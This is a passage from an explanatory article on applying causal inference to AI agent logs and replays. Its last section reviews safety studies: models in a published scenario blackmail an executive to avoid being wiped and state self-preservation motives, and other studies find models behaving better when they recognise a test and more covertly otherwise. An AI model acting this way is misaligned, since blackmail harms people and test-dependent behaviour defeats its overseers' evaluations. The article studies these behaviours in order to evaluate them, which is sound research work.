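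For pass-or-fail outcomes, this range is always 100 percentage points wide and includes zero. According to *A First Course in Causal Inference*, the statistician William Cochran tried the same idea on missing survey answers in 1953 and abandoned it because the results were often very conservative.

Further assumptions narrow the range. *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (2020) recommends adding them one at a time and reporting how much each contributes:

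| Assumptions, each added to those above | Effect of testing first |
|---|---|
| Consistency only | −25 to 75 points |
| Difficulty is the only confounder | −2.5 to 47.5 points |
| Testing first never turns a success into a failure | 2.5 to 47.5 points |
| Testing first adds at most 10 points on easy tasks | 2.5 to 7.5 points |

The second row uses the 5-point effect found in the log for hard tasks and leaves only the effect on easy tasks uncertain. *Non-overlap Average Treatment Effect Bounds* (2025) develops estimates and confidence intervals for bounds of this type. The width of the bounds is proportional to the share of cases without overlap. If 5% of runs lacked a comparison, the range would be 5 points wide. But He and colleagues saw no variation at half of the 10 places from which they restarted an agent, and a share that large would give a range of 50 points.

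The third assumption determines the sign of the effect even if no easy run skipped testing. It is doubtful for agents, because a test can pass even though the code is still wrong, or take up time that the agent needed for the fix. The last row is the most informative, but it depends on a figure that someone has to justify with evidence from outside the log, perhaps by replaying a few easy tasks.

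### Behaviours with many versions

So far, testing has been a yes-or-no choice. In *Causal Inference with High-Dimensional Treatments*, Kramer, Kennedy and Opper (2026) study treatments with many versions, such as the different commands an agent might run. With n cases and k equally common versions, each version has n/k cases. They prove that, without further assumptions, no method can guarantee an average squared error much below k/n. For example, a log of 10,000 steps would contain about 200 cases of each command if the agent used 50 commands equally often. If every step's text were distinct, the log would contain only one case of each text.

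The estimates can be much more accurate if all but a few versions lead to the same average outcome. With n cases and k versions, of which only s differ, the achievable error is around s × log(k)/n. For 1,000 cases, 100 versions and two exceptions, this is 0.009, compared with 0.1 for k/n. The proof also assumes that the versions are about equally common. Even under both assumptions, useful estimates are impossible once there are as many versions as cases.

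Agent steps rarely meet these conditions. Most rewordings of a thought plausibly make no difference, but there are nearly as many exact wordings as steps. Grouping the steps into commands makes k small enough, but agents use some commands constantly and others almost never, and there is little reason to expect searching, editing and deleting to have the same average outcome.

Kramer and colleagues also consider a list of behaviours that each run either shows or lacks. Their model needs less data because every run helps to estimate every effect. It assumes that the effects add together, which was not true in the earlier bug example, where running the tests added 20 points after the agent opened the right file and 40 after it opened the wrong one. Analysts can include particular combinations of behaviours as extra treatments. The model also treats the list as a single treatment, although an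 agent's early behaviour influences its later behaviour.

### Comparing two drafts of the same step

Athey, Imbens and Ji (2026), in *Estimating Causal Effects from Data Generated by Stochastic Algorithms*, consider text that is unique to each user. In their main example, a language model writes personalised loan pitches, and they ask whether concrete pitches win more approvals. People who like concrete pitches may receive more of them and also approve more loans, which confounds a simple comparison.

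The solution is to record a second pitch that each person could have received, and to keep only the pairs with one concrete pitch and one vague pitch. Among the people with these pairs, the analysis compares those who saw the concrete pitch with those who saw the vague one. Chance decided which pitch each person saw, so this removes the confounding even if nobody recorded the person's tastes.

The same design would work for an agent's steps. Suppose half of 1,000 runs involve a confused agent, and we can't tell which from the log. Confused agents express doubt at a given step 80% of the time and succeed in 30% of runs. The others express doubt 20% of the time and succeed in 70% of runs. Expressing doubt has no effect on success. But runs with doubt succeed 38% of the time and runs without it 62%, so doubt appears to lower the success rate by 24 percentage points.

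Now suppose the developer draws a second draft of each step from the same history, without carrying it out. For both kinds of agent, exactly one of the two drafts expresses doubt in 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 32% of runs. That gives 320 mixed pairs, half of them from confused agents. The success rate in these runs is 50% whether or not the draft the agent used expressed doubt, so the false effect disappears.

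The chance that two drafts differ is 2e(1 − e), where e is the propensity. The comparison therefore estimates the same effect as overlap weights, but does not require knowing or estimating e.

Athey and colleagues also provide weights for systems that choose between two fixed candidates and favour one of them, and suggest estimating the weights by sampling more responses. Using those weights here would be a mistake, because the two drafts came independently from the same model and were equally likely to be the one the agent used. Weighting each run by the inverse of the probability that its agent would write that text would give success rates of 62% for runs with doubt and 38% for runs without, a false benefit of 24 points.

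The main assumption is that both drafts come from the same random process, with the same model version, context and settings. Athey and colleagues propose a test of this assumption for data with several extra drafts per case. Among cases where 30% of the extra drafts show the feature, about 30% of the texts used should show it too. The assumption suits agents well if the developer has saved the full context and still has the model. Generating the second draft requires only one more model response.

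The estimate includes the effects of whatever tends to accompany the feature. For example, drafts that express doubt may also name a different file. An analyst can separate the effect of doubt from the effect of the file by keeping only pairs that differ in doubt but name the same file, if there are enough of them. Athey and colleagues consider the combined effect more relevant for a developer who wants to encourage doubt in general. But a prompt might produce doubt in situations where both drafts are now confident, and the mixed pairs provide no evidence about those situations.

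## Experiments that change instructions or replay runs

Comparing two drafts works only at steps where the agent might have acted differently anyway. A developer who changes the agent's instructions or its next action can also study choices that the agent never makes on its own. Such experiments can show whether estimates from logs are right. Economists began checking their methods against experiments in the 1980s.

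### Four decades of checking against LaLonde's experiment

The job-training programme that LaLonde studied offered up to 12 months of training to people with very poor job prospects. Among the 722 men in the randomised data, training raised 1978 earnings by $886. When LaLonde instead compared the trainees with men from national surveys, estimates using the largest survey group ranged from a loss of $8,870 to a gain of $1,714, depending on the regression. Estimates using Heckman's correction for self-selection also varied widely.

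*Comparing Experimental and Nonexperimental Methods* (Imbens and Xu, 2024) reviews what economists have learned since LaLonde's criticism. In 1999, Rajeev Dehejia and Sadek Wahba narrowed the data to men whose 1974 earnings were on record, for whom the experimental effect was $1,794. They discarded men from the survey who were unlike the trainees and got estimates close to that figure, which seemed to answer LaLonde.

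Imbens and Xu applied ten methods, including doubly robust ones, to the same data. After they improved the overlap, most of the methods gave similar estimates. The estimates were also close to the experimental result when the comparison men came from one of the two surveys. With men from the other survey, the estimates were all losses, with large standard errors, while the experimental effect for the remaining men was a gain of $306.

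Even the agreement with the first survey may have been luck. Imbens and Xu ran a placebo test by estimating the "effect" of training on earnings in 1975, before the training happened, when the true effect had to be zero. Every method found a large loss with both surveys, even after trimming. The trainees evidently differed from the survey men in ways that the other variables did not capture. The estimates for particular kinds of men were also poor. Before trimming, they ranged from −$5,667 to $7,102 with the first survey, compared with −$236 to $3,817 in the experiment.

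Imbens and Xu conclude that good overlap makes the choice of method less important, but that the result is causal only if there is no unmeasured confounding. Data from a study of Massachusetts lottery players, which included six years of earlier earnings, did pass the placebo test, supporting this assumption.

Analysts of agent logs could also use placebo tests. Suppose they want to know whether scattered editing after step 10 causes failure. They could first use the number of errors in steps 1 to 10 as the outcome, without adjusting for those errors. Later edits can't have caused earlier errors. If the runs with scattered edits had more early errors even after adjusting for other variables, those runs were already going worse, and the analysts would have reason to distrust their main estimate.

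A real experiment is better, and for agents it is often cheap. LaLonde's data took years to collect, and many participants missed their follow-up interviews. For *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) made 2,000 new runs for about $1,600, or 80 cents each.

### Instructions as encouragement

A developer can ask an agent to test its work, but the agent may not comply, or it might have tested without being asked. The developer can randomly choose which runs get the instruction, then record both whether the agent tests and the outcome. Economists call this an encouragement design.

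Let Z be 1 if the agent gets the instruction, A be 1 if it tests, and Y be 1 if it succeeds. The Wald ratio, named after the statistician Abraham Wald, is

(E[Y | Z = 1] − E[Y | Z = 0]) / (E[A | Z = 1] − E[A | Z = 0]).

The ratio is the instruction's effect on success divided by its effect on testing. If the instruction raises the share of runs with testing from 20% to 70% and the success rate from 60% to 62%, the ratio is 2/50, or 4 percentage points.

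The division makes sense because the instruction changes whether the agent tests in only some of the runs. In the others, the agent would test with or without the instruction, or would test in neither case. If the instruction affects success only through testing, it doesn't change the outcomes of those other runs. If, in addition, no agent tests only when it isn't asked to, the whole gain of 2 points comes from the 50% of runs in which the agent tests because of the instruction, which economists call the compliers. The average gain among compliers must then be 4 points.

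The exclusion restriction is the assumption that the instruction affects success only through the behaviour. Randomly assigning the instruction does not guarantee this. An instruction to test might also improve results by making the agent more careful in general, and the ratio would then overstate the effect of testing.

The Wald ratio removes confounding without a record of the confounders, because it compares runs with the instruction to runs without it. It also doesn't need overlap in the original logs, because an instruction can create the missing runs if an agent never tests on its own. However, the result applies only to the compliers, and a different instruction would produce different compliers.

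### Do agents benefit from writing tests?

Chen and colleagues studied this with six language models and 500 real bugs from SWE-bench Verified, a standard coding benchmark. All the agents used a simple scaffold that let them run any command. The original prompt included advice to test edge cases but did not specify how. GPT-5.2 created a new test file in 2.4% of runs and solved 71.8% of the tasks, while Kimi K2 Thinking created one in 97.6% of runs and solved 63.4%.

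They then changed the prompt for four models, telling two to write at least one new test file and two not to write any. GPT-5.2 began writing tests on 93.2% of the tasks and solved 359 tasks with both the original and changed prompts. Kimi K2 Thinking mostly stopped writing tests and solved 13 fewer tasks, a change of −2.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval −6.4 to +1.2).

Their published counts are enough to calculate the Wald ratios. Each interval below is the confidence interval for the change in success divided by the change in test writing. This ignores the uncertainty in the change in test writing, which is much smaller.

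| Model | Runs with a new test file | Tasks solved | Effect of writing tests, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 12 → 478 | 359 → 359 | 0 (−3.0 to 3.0) |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 310 → 489 | 371 → 366 | −2.8 (−9.5 to 3.9) |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 488 → 151 | 317 → 304 | +3.9 (−1.8 to 9.5) |
| DeepSeek v3.2 Reasoner | 442 → 73 | 300 → 291 | +2.4 (−3.0 to 7.9) |

The result for GPT-5.2 is the most informative because it makes a large benefit from tests unlikely for a model that seldom writes test files by choice. Kimi might gain nothing from its tests, or more than 9 points. Chen and colleagues likewise warn that their results do not show that agents work equally well without new tests.

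The same data allow a comparison like LaLonde's. In its original runs, DeepSeek solved 277 of the 442 tasks for which it wrote a test file (63%) and 23 of the other 58 (40%). An analyst with only those logs would estimate that writing a test file raises the success rate by 23 percentage points, which is far outside the interval from the experiment.

Task difficulty does not seem to explain the gap. In the second set of runs, DeepSeek again wrote almost no tests on those same 58 tasks, but it solved 33 of them (57%). It solved 58% of the other 442 tasks, where it had now mostly stopped writing tests, so the two groups seem about equally hard. Something else probably went wrong in many of the original runs without tests. An agent that gave up early, for example, would have left neither a test file nor a working fix. Comparing runs on the same task would not remove this kind of confounding.

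### Limits of the test-writing experiment

The exclusion restriction is doubtful here. The prompt for Kimi and DeepSeek also removed the advice about edge cases and forbade any new scripts, including those that only reproduce the bug. If losing those scripts lowered Kimi's score by 2.6 points, then its test files had no effect. Dividing by the change in behaviour magnifies any such side effect. A side effect of 1 point shifts the ratio by 1.5 points for Kimi and by 2.8 points for Gemini, whose test writing changed less.

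Chen and colleagues also didn't assign the prompts to runs at random. They downloaded the original runs from a public leaderboard and added the new ones later. For three of the four models, the new runs used a later release of the scaffold, and some also reached the model through a different provider, so Chen and colleagues don't attribute the differences solely to the prompts. Running both prompts afresh, in random order, would solve this problem but cost roughly twice as much.

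Each model also attempted each task only once per prompt. With the new prompt, GPT-5.2 solved 27 tasks it had failed before and failed 27 it had solved. This could be pure luck, although Chen and colleagues present it as a change hidden by the equal totals. If GPT-5.2 had a 50% chance of solving each of 108 tasks and always got the same result on the rest, two sets of runs with identical prompts would differ on 54 tasks on average. Repeating the runs with the original prompt would show how many results change even when the prompt stays the same.

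The experiment also measures a narrow behaviour, because a run counts as having tests only if the agent creates a Python file with a name such as "test_fix.py". An agent without such a file may still run the project's own tests or check its work with a one-line command. The test files vary too. Those in Kimi's original successful runs contained on average about 19 statements that print a value and 3 that check one. An agent told to write a test might write a worse one than it would have written by choice.

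Chen and colleagues changed whether agents wrote new test files at any point in the run, while the log studies measured somewhat different behaviours. In the CoderForge logs, tests made up a larger share of early commands in passing runs than in failing ones. Mehtiyev and Assunção found that agents which put more effort into validation succeed more often. Ceka and colleagues, as summarised in *Inside the Scaffold* (2026), found a strong correlation between success and writing tests early. Of these three findings, only the last is about creating tests, and it also involves timing.

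The experiment therefore doesn't refute the log studies, and running the project's existing tests before the first edit could still help a great deal. But it does show that developers should test an instruction based on such a correlation before adopting it. *What Resolve Rate Hides* (2026), which compares successful and failed runs in detail, likewise leaves the question of whether changing prompts or tools improves agents to future experiments. To test the CoderForge finding, researchers would need to instruct agents to run existing tests early and measure what share of their early commands run tests.

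### How many replays one step needs

An instruction affects the whole run. To study a single step, an evaluator can restart the agent many times from the same history and randomly assign one of two actions each time. This is a randomised experiment in which the replays are exactly matched on their past. It needs no propensity model and works even if the agent would never have chosen one of the actions, although forcing text that a model would not write creates other problems. The tools must also be safe to use repeatedly. Shah used mock tools because an agent can't take back a real refund.

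The difficulty is the number of replays. With n replays of each action, the standard error of the difference in success rates is

√((p₁(1 − p₁) + p₀(1 − p₀)) / n),

where p₁ and p₀ are the two success rates. Researchers usually want an 80% chance of detecting a real effect at the 5% significance level, which requires the effect to be about 2.8 standard errors. For success rates of 45% and 55%, that gives

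n = 2.8² × (0.2475 + 0.2475) / 0.1² ≈ 390.

Smaller effects need many more replays:

| True effect, centred on 50% | Replays needed for each action |
|---|---|
| 50 points | 12 |
| 30 points | 40 |
| 20 points | 94 |
| 10 points | 390 |
| 5 points | 1,570 |

He and colleagues used eight replays per action. If one action succeeds in two of its eight replays and the other in six, the gap is 50 points, but a standard test gives a p-value of 0.13. It is unsurprising, then, that none of their 190 step effects remained significant after correction for multiple tests. Before the correction, 5.3% of the effects were significant at the 5% level, about what chance alone would produce.

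He and colleagues graded each run by the share of relevant files it found rather than as a pass or failure, so the table applies only roughly to their study. But their study seems to have the same problem. All eight replays received the same score at more than half of the points they studied.

He and colleagues offer another explanation, that uncertainty belongs to the task rather than the step, so more replays would be unlikely to help much. They found that which task the agent faced explained 64% of the differences in how much the replays varied, while a step's position and type explained almost nothing. But this measures how unpredictable the outcomes were, not how much a particular action changed the average outcome. An agent could face a task with very uncertain results and still improve its chances by 10 percentage points at one step. With eight replays, He and colleagues could not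 have distinguished that effect from zero.

Measuring all 190 effects with 390 replays of each action would take about 148,000 replays, or 41 days of continuous running at the speed He and colleagues achieved. A strict correction for 190 tests would raise the number of replays needed to about 1,000 for each action.

Evaluators can learn much more from the same number of replays by studying a behaviour instead of a single step. The 780 replays needed to measure one step in one run could instead cover 390 different histories, with one replay of each action. This would take about five hours and would usually be enough to detect an average effect of 10 points across those histories. A developer could use the result to decide whether to encourage the behaviour, but not to explain why a particular run failed.

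### When a second look helps an agent recover

Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Harnesses Lose the Signal*, used this kind of design to study recovery from errors. Their agent, built on Qwen3-14B, carried out household tasks in ALFWorld, a text simulation. A quarter of the way through a run, they sometimes showed it a description of its surroundings from two actions earlier. They then split the run into two copies. In one, the software made the agent look around again, which they call a refresh, while in the other the agent continued without this step.

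These are the results for 106 tasks when the refresh came immediately:

| What the agent had seen | Failures turned into successes | Successes turned into failures | Net effect, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct description | 2 | 6 | −3.8 (−9.4 to 0.9) |
| Out-of-date description | 17 | 10 | +6.6 (−2.8 to 16.0) |

With an out-of-date description, the refresh changed 27 outcomes for a net gain of seven, so the average hides both gains and losses. A developer who saw only the average might add the refresh everywhere and break runs that were going well. But neither average is clearly different from zero, and in a second group of 100 tasks the effects were 0 and +4 points.

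Counting rescues and harms is normally impossible, but Xiao and colleagues could do it because their agent always chose the most likely token, which removes randomness from both copies. The counts therefore apply only to an agent run this way. Such an agent can also be very sensitive to small changes in its input, so some of the 27 outcomes might have changed after any interruption. Adding an irrelevant line of text instead of a refresh would show how many.

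Some other comparisons help explain the benefit. In a separate set of 67 tasks with out-of-date descriptions, a refresh four actions later raised success by 13.4 points. When the software performed the same refresh but hid the result from the agent, success still rose by 10.5 points. Asking the agent to reconsider its plan without a refresh raised success by only 1.5 points. The hidden refresh also rescued eight of the ten tasks that the full refresh rescued. The refresh helped, but it doesn't follow that the agent needed correct information.

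Xiao and colleagues also trained a simple program to decide when to refresh. On 75 new tasks, each tried under four conditions, it raised success from 70.3% to 73.3%, rescuing 11 runs and harming 2. It did not clearly beat a program that refreshed about as often but only looked for signs of an error. The overall gain depends on how often errors occur, and the researchers had tampered with the description in three of the four conditions. The gain was 9.3 points with the two-step error and zero with correct descriptions. If one run in 20 had the two-step error and the rest had correct descriptions, the average gain would be about half a point.

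### Testing the scores that train agents

Some training methods score each step of a run separately, so that the model learns more from the steps that mattered. Haiyue Zhang (2026), in *Credit Without Ground Truth*, checked two kinds of score against replays. One came from a language model that labelled each step good, neutral or bad. The other, called implicit credit, used the probability that a model assigns to an action when given the run's outcome.

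Zhang first checked whether the replays were reliable enough to serve as a standard. At each of 172 steps from 43 ALFWorld runs, Zhang compared the agent's action with four alternatives. Zhang replayed every action 16 times, then repeated the process with new random seeds, for 27,520 replays in total. With conservative confidence intervals, only 3 of the 172 effects in the second set differed clearly from zero.

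Effect sizes were fairly similar across the two sets of replays, with a correlation of 0.74. The rankings of steps by importance were much less similar, with a correlation of 0.33. This is probably because a few steps had large effects both times, while most had effects near zero, so their order varied by chance. Within single runs, the typical correlation between the two rankings was higher, at 0.60, but Zhang could calculate it for only 29 of the 43 runs because of ties.

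The judge's scores had a typical rank correlation of 0.11 with the effects measured in earlier replays (three per action), which is weak but unlikely to be chance. The correlation for implicit credit was 0.02, which could easily be chance. Noise in the replays would lower both correlations, so both scores may be better than they look. A judge might also score well just by noticing which types of action tend to matter.

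In a more practical test, Zhang checked whether the scores helped to repair failed runs. For each of 30 failures, Zhang used a score to pick one of four steps, then chose the alternative action that had done best in the first set of replays. Zhang measured that action's success on the second set, so that luck in the first set would not inflate the result.

At steps chosen by implicit credit, replacing the action succeeded 8.5 points more often than repeating it (interval 0.6 to 20.6). Replacing actions in the same way at randomly chosen steps did nearly as well, with implicit credit ahead by 3.3 points (interval −2.1 to 13.3). Most of the benefit may therefore have come from trying alternatives rather than from knowing where the run went wrong. That may be enough for a developer who only wants to rescue runs, but the repairs are not evidence that implicit credit finds the cause of a failure.

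Zhang also trained a small model for six rounds, once with information about how each run ended and once without it. The model succeeded on 77 of 128 tasks before training, and the two trained versions succeeded on 70 and 72. The version with the information had little chance to benefit from it, because rewards differed within only 7 of its 96 groups of practice runs.

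## Whether a model's stated reasons cause its misconduct

People who test models for dangerous behaviour often read the reasoning a model writes before it acts. They tend to conclude that a motive the model stated made it misbehave, or that the model behaved well because it had written that it was probably in a test. Both conclusions treat a sentence in the record as a cause, so researchers can check them as they would check any other step, by replaying the run with the sentence changed or removed.

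### A stated motive for blackmail

In a scenario that Anthropic published in 2025, a model works as a company's email assistant, Alex. It reads that an executive is having an affair and plans to wipe the model at 5 pm that day. Some models threaten to reveal the affair. Their reasoning may include a line such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations", which readers would naturally take as the motive.

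Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*, tested whether a model's stated reasons cause its misconduct, using four open reasoning models. They collected 20 runs from each model that ended in blackmail. For every sentence in a run, they cut the run just before that sentence and had the model write the rest again 100 times. They then measured how far the mix of final responses moved when the new sentence differed in meaning from the old one. They sorted the responses into six classes, from accepting the shutdown to explicit blackmail.

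At first, removing any kind of sentence from a model's reasoning seemed to matter about equally. But a model often restates an idea after it has been removed, which can hide the idea's effect. Suppose a model commits blackmail in 80% of runs if some idea appears in its reasoning and in 20% if the idea never appears. If the model restates the idea 90% of the time after one removal, the blackmail rate falls only to 0.9 × 80% + 0.1 × 20% = 74%. The removal seems to lower the rate by 6 percentage points, when losing the idea altogether would lower it by 60.

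Macar and colleagues therefore kept resampling until the idea no longer reappeared. Statements about self-preservation took only about one to four attempts to remove, the fewest of any category in all four models. Removing them hardly changed the mix of responses. The Kullback–Leibler divergence was between 0.001 and 0.003, and for a yes-or-no outcome with a rate near 50%, a divergence of 0.003 is a change of about 4 percentage points. Planning sentences, such as a proposal to email the executive about the affair, had larger effects.

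The result for plans partly follows from the method, because a model can hardly send a blackmail email if its reasoning never contains anything like a plan to send one. The result for self-preservation is more informative, because nothing in the procedure forces that effect to be small.

Macar and colleagues replayed only runs that had ended in blackmail, so many of the histories they used were probably already likely to end that way. Each replay is a fair comparison for its own history, but a statement about survival might matter more in a run whose outcome was less certain.

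Removing the statement also leaves the emails about the wipe in the prompt, so a model that tends to avoid shutdown could act on that tendency without writing it down. Macar and colleagues therefore call their result a null finding about the statements, and don't claim to have settled whether self-preservation plays a part in current models.

To test the motive itself, an evaluator has to change the situation, for example by deleting the emails about the wipe and keeping those about the affair. *Why Did My Model Do That?* applies this approach to a different act, in which the model Kimi K2.5 found a document about surveillance and reported it in 65% of runs. When the researchers replaced the surveillance material with mundane text, the rate fell to zero. The surveillance material therefore triggered the reports, but this experiment can't show which of several possible reasons the model had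 for responding to it.

### Sentences the model would not have written

In many earlier experiments, researchers edited a model's reasoning by hand. Macar and colleagues tested whether such edits are a good substitute for sentences the model writes itself. They inserted thoughts that might discourage blackmail, such as doubt, ethical considerations or a reminder of the alternatives. Some of the sentences were off-policy, meaning the model would be unlikely to produce them at that point. They wrote some of these themselves and took others from different models or from other runs of the same model. To get on-policy sentences, they had the model write many candidates for the next sentence and kept those closest to the intended meaning.

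The off-policy sentences had almost no effect on the final decision, while the on-policy ones had much larger effects and eliminated blackmail for some targets. The results were similar in a second scenario, where the misconduct was whistleblowing.

The two kinds of edit looked much more alike in the short run. In the blackmail scenario, the text around the insertion showed a change of plan after 67% of on-policy sentences and 62% to 65% of off-policy ones. But the models often ignored the off-policy sentences or soon overwrote them, so an evaluator who read only the next few lines would wrongly think both kinds of edit had worked.

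This is a positivity problem. An off-policy sentence has a propensity close to zero given the history, so its effect can't be estimated from logs. Researchers can insert the sentence during replay and measure what follows. This gives a causal effect, but of a different intervention, in which the model continues from text that doesn't fit what came before. Even if handwritten doubt has no effect on blackmail, doubt the model generates itself might have one.

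Sentences from the same model's other runs did no better than the handwritten ones, even though they matched the model's usual style and only their context was wrong. Whether a sentence fits the argument so far therefore seems to matter more than whether it matches the model's style.

On-policy sentences also have limits. If none of the candidates expresses doubt, the evaluator has nothing to insert and faces the same gap as someone who has only logs. As with pairs of drafts, a candidate that expresses doubt may also introduce something else, such as a plan to write to a colleague first, which could account for some of the larger effect.

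### Runs that mention a test

Researchers call a model's recognition that it is being tested "evaluation awareness". It worries them because a model that behaves well only when it recognises a test will look safer than it is.

Anthropic's blackmail study, as quoted by the software developer Simon Willison, found that Claude Opus 4 "would blackmail far more" when it had stated in its reasoning that the scenario was real. One possible explanation is that the model suppresses this behaviour when it classifies a scenario as a test.

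The comparison is confounded even if every run began with the same prompt, because the runs have diverged by the time the model makes its statement partway through its reasoning. The next sentence is random among runs with the same full history, but this comparison pools runs with different histories.

Wariness early in some runs could produce the whole gap in blackmail rates, just as hidden confusion could make an agent's doubt look harmful. It would make the model more likely to call the scenario a test and less likely to commit blackmail, even if calling it a test had no effect.

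If the wariness is reluctance to harm someone, the model would behave just as well outside a test, but if it is unspoken recognition of the test, the good behaviour may disappear in real use. The log looks the same to the evaluator in both cases. Deleting the sentence would change nothing in either case, because the state it describes was already affecting the run.

A model may also reach its decision first and then write text that fits it. Macar and colleagues found an example when they had a model screen job applications. Runs containing "Therefore, the answer is no" ended in rejection 99% of the time, but the sentence itself had a minuscule effect because the earlier reasoning had already determined the decision.

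Zhuang and Aranguri (2026) make a larger comparison of the same kind in *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal*. They collected 500 responses from the open model Qwen3-32B to each of 52 harmful requests, choosing requests that often led it to mention a test. The model refused in 63.3% of the responses that mentioned a test and 36.3% of those that did not. When every request is weighted equally, the rates are 60.9% and 40.1%, so differences between the requests account for about 6 points of the 27-point gap.

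Refusals also varied with the type of test the model described. In a slightly larger set of 55 requests, the model refused 80% of the time when it described a test of its safety and 43% when it described a test of its abilities. An overall rate of "evaluation awareness" combines these two groups despite their very different refusal rates.

### Adding the words and taking them out

To find out whether the words themselves matter, Zhuang and Aranguri took one response to each request in which the model had not mentioned a test. They cut its reasoning at a random sentence, added a sentence beginning "Wait, the user might be testing", and had the model continue 50 times. These are the results for five of the 12 endings they tried:

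| How the added sentence ended | Refusals |
|---|---|
| "my ability to follow complex instructions" | 48.8% |
| "my abilities" | 55.0% |
| "me" | 58.7% |
| "my boundaries" | 60.4% |
| "my ability to refuse" | 70.7% |

The gap between the top and bottom rows is 21.9 points, and it can't come from earlier differences between the runs because both sentences were inserted into the same 52 histories. However, a sentence about the "ability to refuse" nearly states the expected answer. The gap between the less leading phrases, "my abilities" and "my boundaries", is 5.4 points. The effect also varied greatly between requests. Without the 21 requests that contributed most to the 21.9-point gap, it was only 4.6 points.

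Zhuang and Aranguri didn't insert a neutral sentence for comparison, so it is harder to say what mentioning a test does in general. The model refused in 42.3% of the 52 original responses and in 58.7% of responses after the inserted sentence that ended in "me", but any interruption that starts with "Wait" might lead a model to reconsider a harmful request.

They also tested removing the model's mention of a test. In responses to 44 of the requests where the model had mentioned one unprompted, they cut off the reasoning either just before or just after that sentence and had the model continue. The model brought up the test again after about two-thirds of the cuts made before the sentence, more than half the time in the next sentence.

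Comparing only the continuations in which the idea did not reappear would introduce selection bias. When the removed sentence described a test of abilities, the model refused in 54.0% of the continuations that mentioned a test again and 32.9% of those that did not. Continuations without the idea may also differ in other ways, so Zhuang and Aranguri decline to draw a causal conclusion from the removal test.

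Their published counts nevertheless allow a comparison without that selection, which is to include every continuation whether or not the idea came back:

| What the original sentence described | Refusals with the sentence kept | Refusals with the sentence cut |
|---|---|---|
| A test of abilities | 45.5% | 45.7% |
| A test of safety | 74.6% | 73.5% |

The cut works like the instruction in an encouragement design. It reduced the share of runs that mentioned a test from 100% to 61% in the first row and 69% in the second. The Wald ratio therefore gives an estimated effect of mentioning a test of about −0.5 points for abilities and +3.6 points for safety, among the runs where the cut prevented a mention. This assumes that when the model mentions a test again after the cut, the new mention has the same effect as the original would have had. The counts alone don't give reliable confidence intervals,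 because responses to the same request tend to be similar.

The model's own sentences seem to have had little effect, while some of the inserted ones had a large effect. Both results can be right. The insertions introduced a new idea into reasoning that had not mentioned a test. The removals left in place most of the reasoning that had already led the model to that idea.

Other models may respond differently. Zhuang and Aranguri report that in earlier work by Aranguri and Bloom on Kimi K2.5, the sentence itself did drive the change in behaviour. In the talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Hobbhahn describes experiments by Apollo Research and OpenAI in which a model's covert behaviour increased when the researchers removed its reasoning about being in a test, and decreased when they inserted such reasoning from another of the model's transcripts. The inserted text was off-policy in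 Macar and colleagues' sense, because it came from a different context, but it still had an effect.

Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff (2026) ran the broadest test, using eight open models and 500 items from each of four benchmarks. The benchmarks covered harmful requests, scenarios that reward misaligned choices, moral dilemmas and political opinions. As a control, which Zhuang and Aranguri lacked, they also inserted remarks about the model's own thinking that were unrelated to a test. Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026), in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, cite the study as evidence that the words have at most small effects. The table gives the study's results as Cohen's ω, where 0.1 is conventionally considered small.

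| Experiment | Change to the reasoning | Comparison | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhuang and Aranguri, insertion | Mention a test of safety | Mention a test of abilities | Up to 21.9 points more refusals |
| Zhuang and Aranguri, removal | Cut the model's own mention of a test | Keep it | About 1 point or less |
| Apollo, removal | Remove reasoning about a test | Reasoning before the edit | More covert behaviour |
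| Apollo, insertion | Add reasoning about a test | Reasoning before the edit | Less covert behaviour |
| Knecht and colleagues, insertion a third of the way through | Mention a test | Insert an unrelated remark | ω of 0.06 or less |
| Knecht and colleagues, removal | Redraw until no test is mentioned | Keep the mention and redraw the rest | ω of 0.12 or less |

The choice of models and prompts explains part of the disagreement. Knecht and colleagues found that Qwen3-32B, the model Zhuang and Aranguri used for their main results, accounted for most of the effect on harmful requests, while the other seven models hardly changed. The models in Knecht and colleagues' study also seldom gave unsafe answers to begin with, so a mention of a test could make them only slightly safer. By contrast, Zhuang and Aranguri used jailbreak-style requests, and Qwen3-32B complied with them more than half the time.

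Averages can also hide effects that cancel out. On political questions, mentioning a test moved one model's answers 26 points to the left and moved others towards taking no position.

The removal procedure in the broader study has the selection problem described above, because it redraws the reasoning until no mention of a test remains. If a model is also less likely to refuse in runs where it drops the idea, as in Zhuang and Aranguri's data, this selection would exaggerate the effect of removal, yet the measured effect was still small. But the researchers allowed at most 20 attempts, and the models often used them all, so the results may be weak evidence about the runs where the idea was hardest to remove.

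Knecht and colleagues argue that models settle on an answer early and mention the test afterwards. When they inserted the mention at the start of the reasoning, political answers shifted by 11.3 points towards taking no position. The same insertion had almost no effect a third of the way through. This fits their explanation, but it also means that mentioning the test can affect the answer if the mention comes early enough.

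Hobbhahn offers two reasons why the effects at Apollo were only partial. The model may have been weighing several goals, so the prospect of a test was only one consideration. Or the model may still have recognised the test internally after its visible reasoning was removed.

### Changing the state instead of the sentence

Researchers can try to change a hidden state by steering, which means altering a model's internal activity directly. A language model turns text into lists of numbers, called activations, as it reads and writes. Researchers look for a direction in those numbers that distinguishes reasoning about a test from other reasoning, then shift the activations along that direction or opposite to it.

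In *Linear Control of Test Awareness Reveals Differential Compliance in Reasoning Models*, Abdelnabi and Salem (2025) edited the weights of three models, which greatly changed how often the models wrote that they might be in a test. On HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests, Qwen3-32B showed signs of recognising a test in 13% of its responses before the edits. The edits could lower this to zero or raise it to 64%, but how often the models complied with the requests did not change significantly.

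Steering did change behaviour in tasks where the models could use tools, but not always in the same direction. Steering towards evaluation awareness led models to carry out more harmful tasks when the details were obviously fictional. With realistic details, steering Qwen3-32B away from awareness doubled the number of harmful tasks it carried out. A model that recognises a test might refuse because someone is watching, or comply because nobody will get hurt. Evaluation awareness therefore doesn't always make a model look safer than it is.

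Hobbhahn describes a similar experiment in which Anthropic suppressed Claude Sonnet 4.5's internal features connected with fake or suspicious content. The model then mentioned tests less often and misbehaved more, which is consistent with it having behaved better because it recognised the tests.

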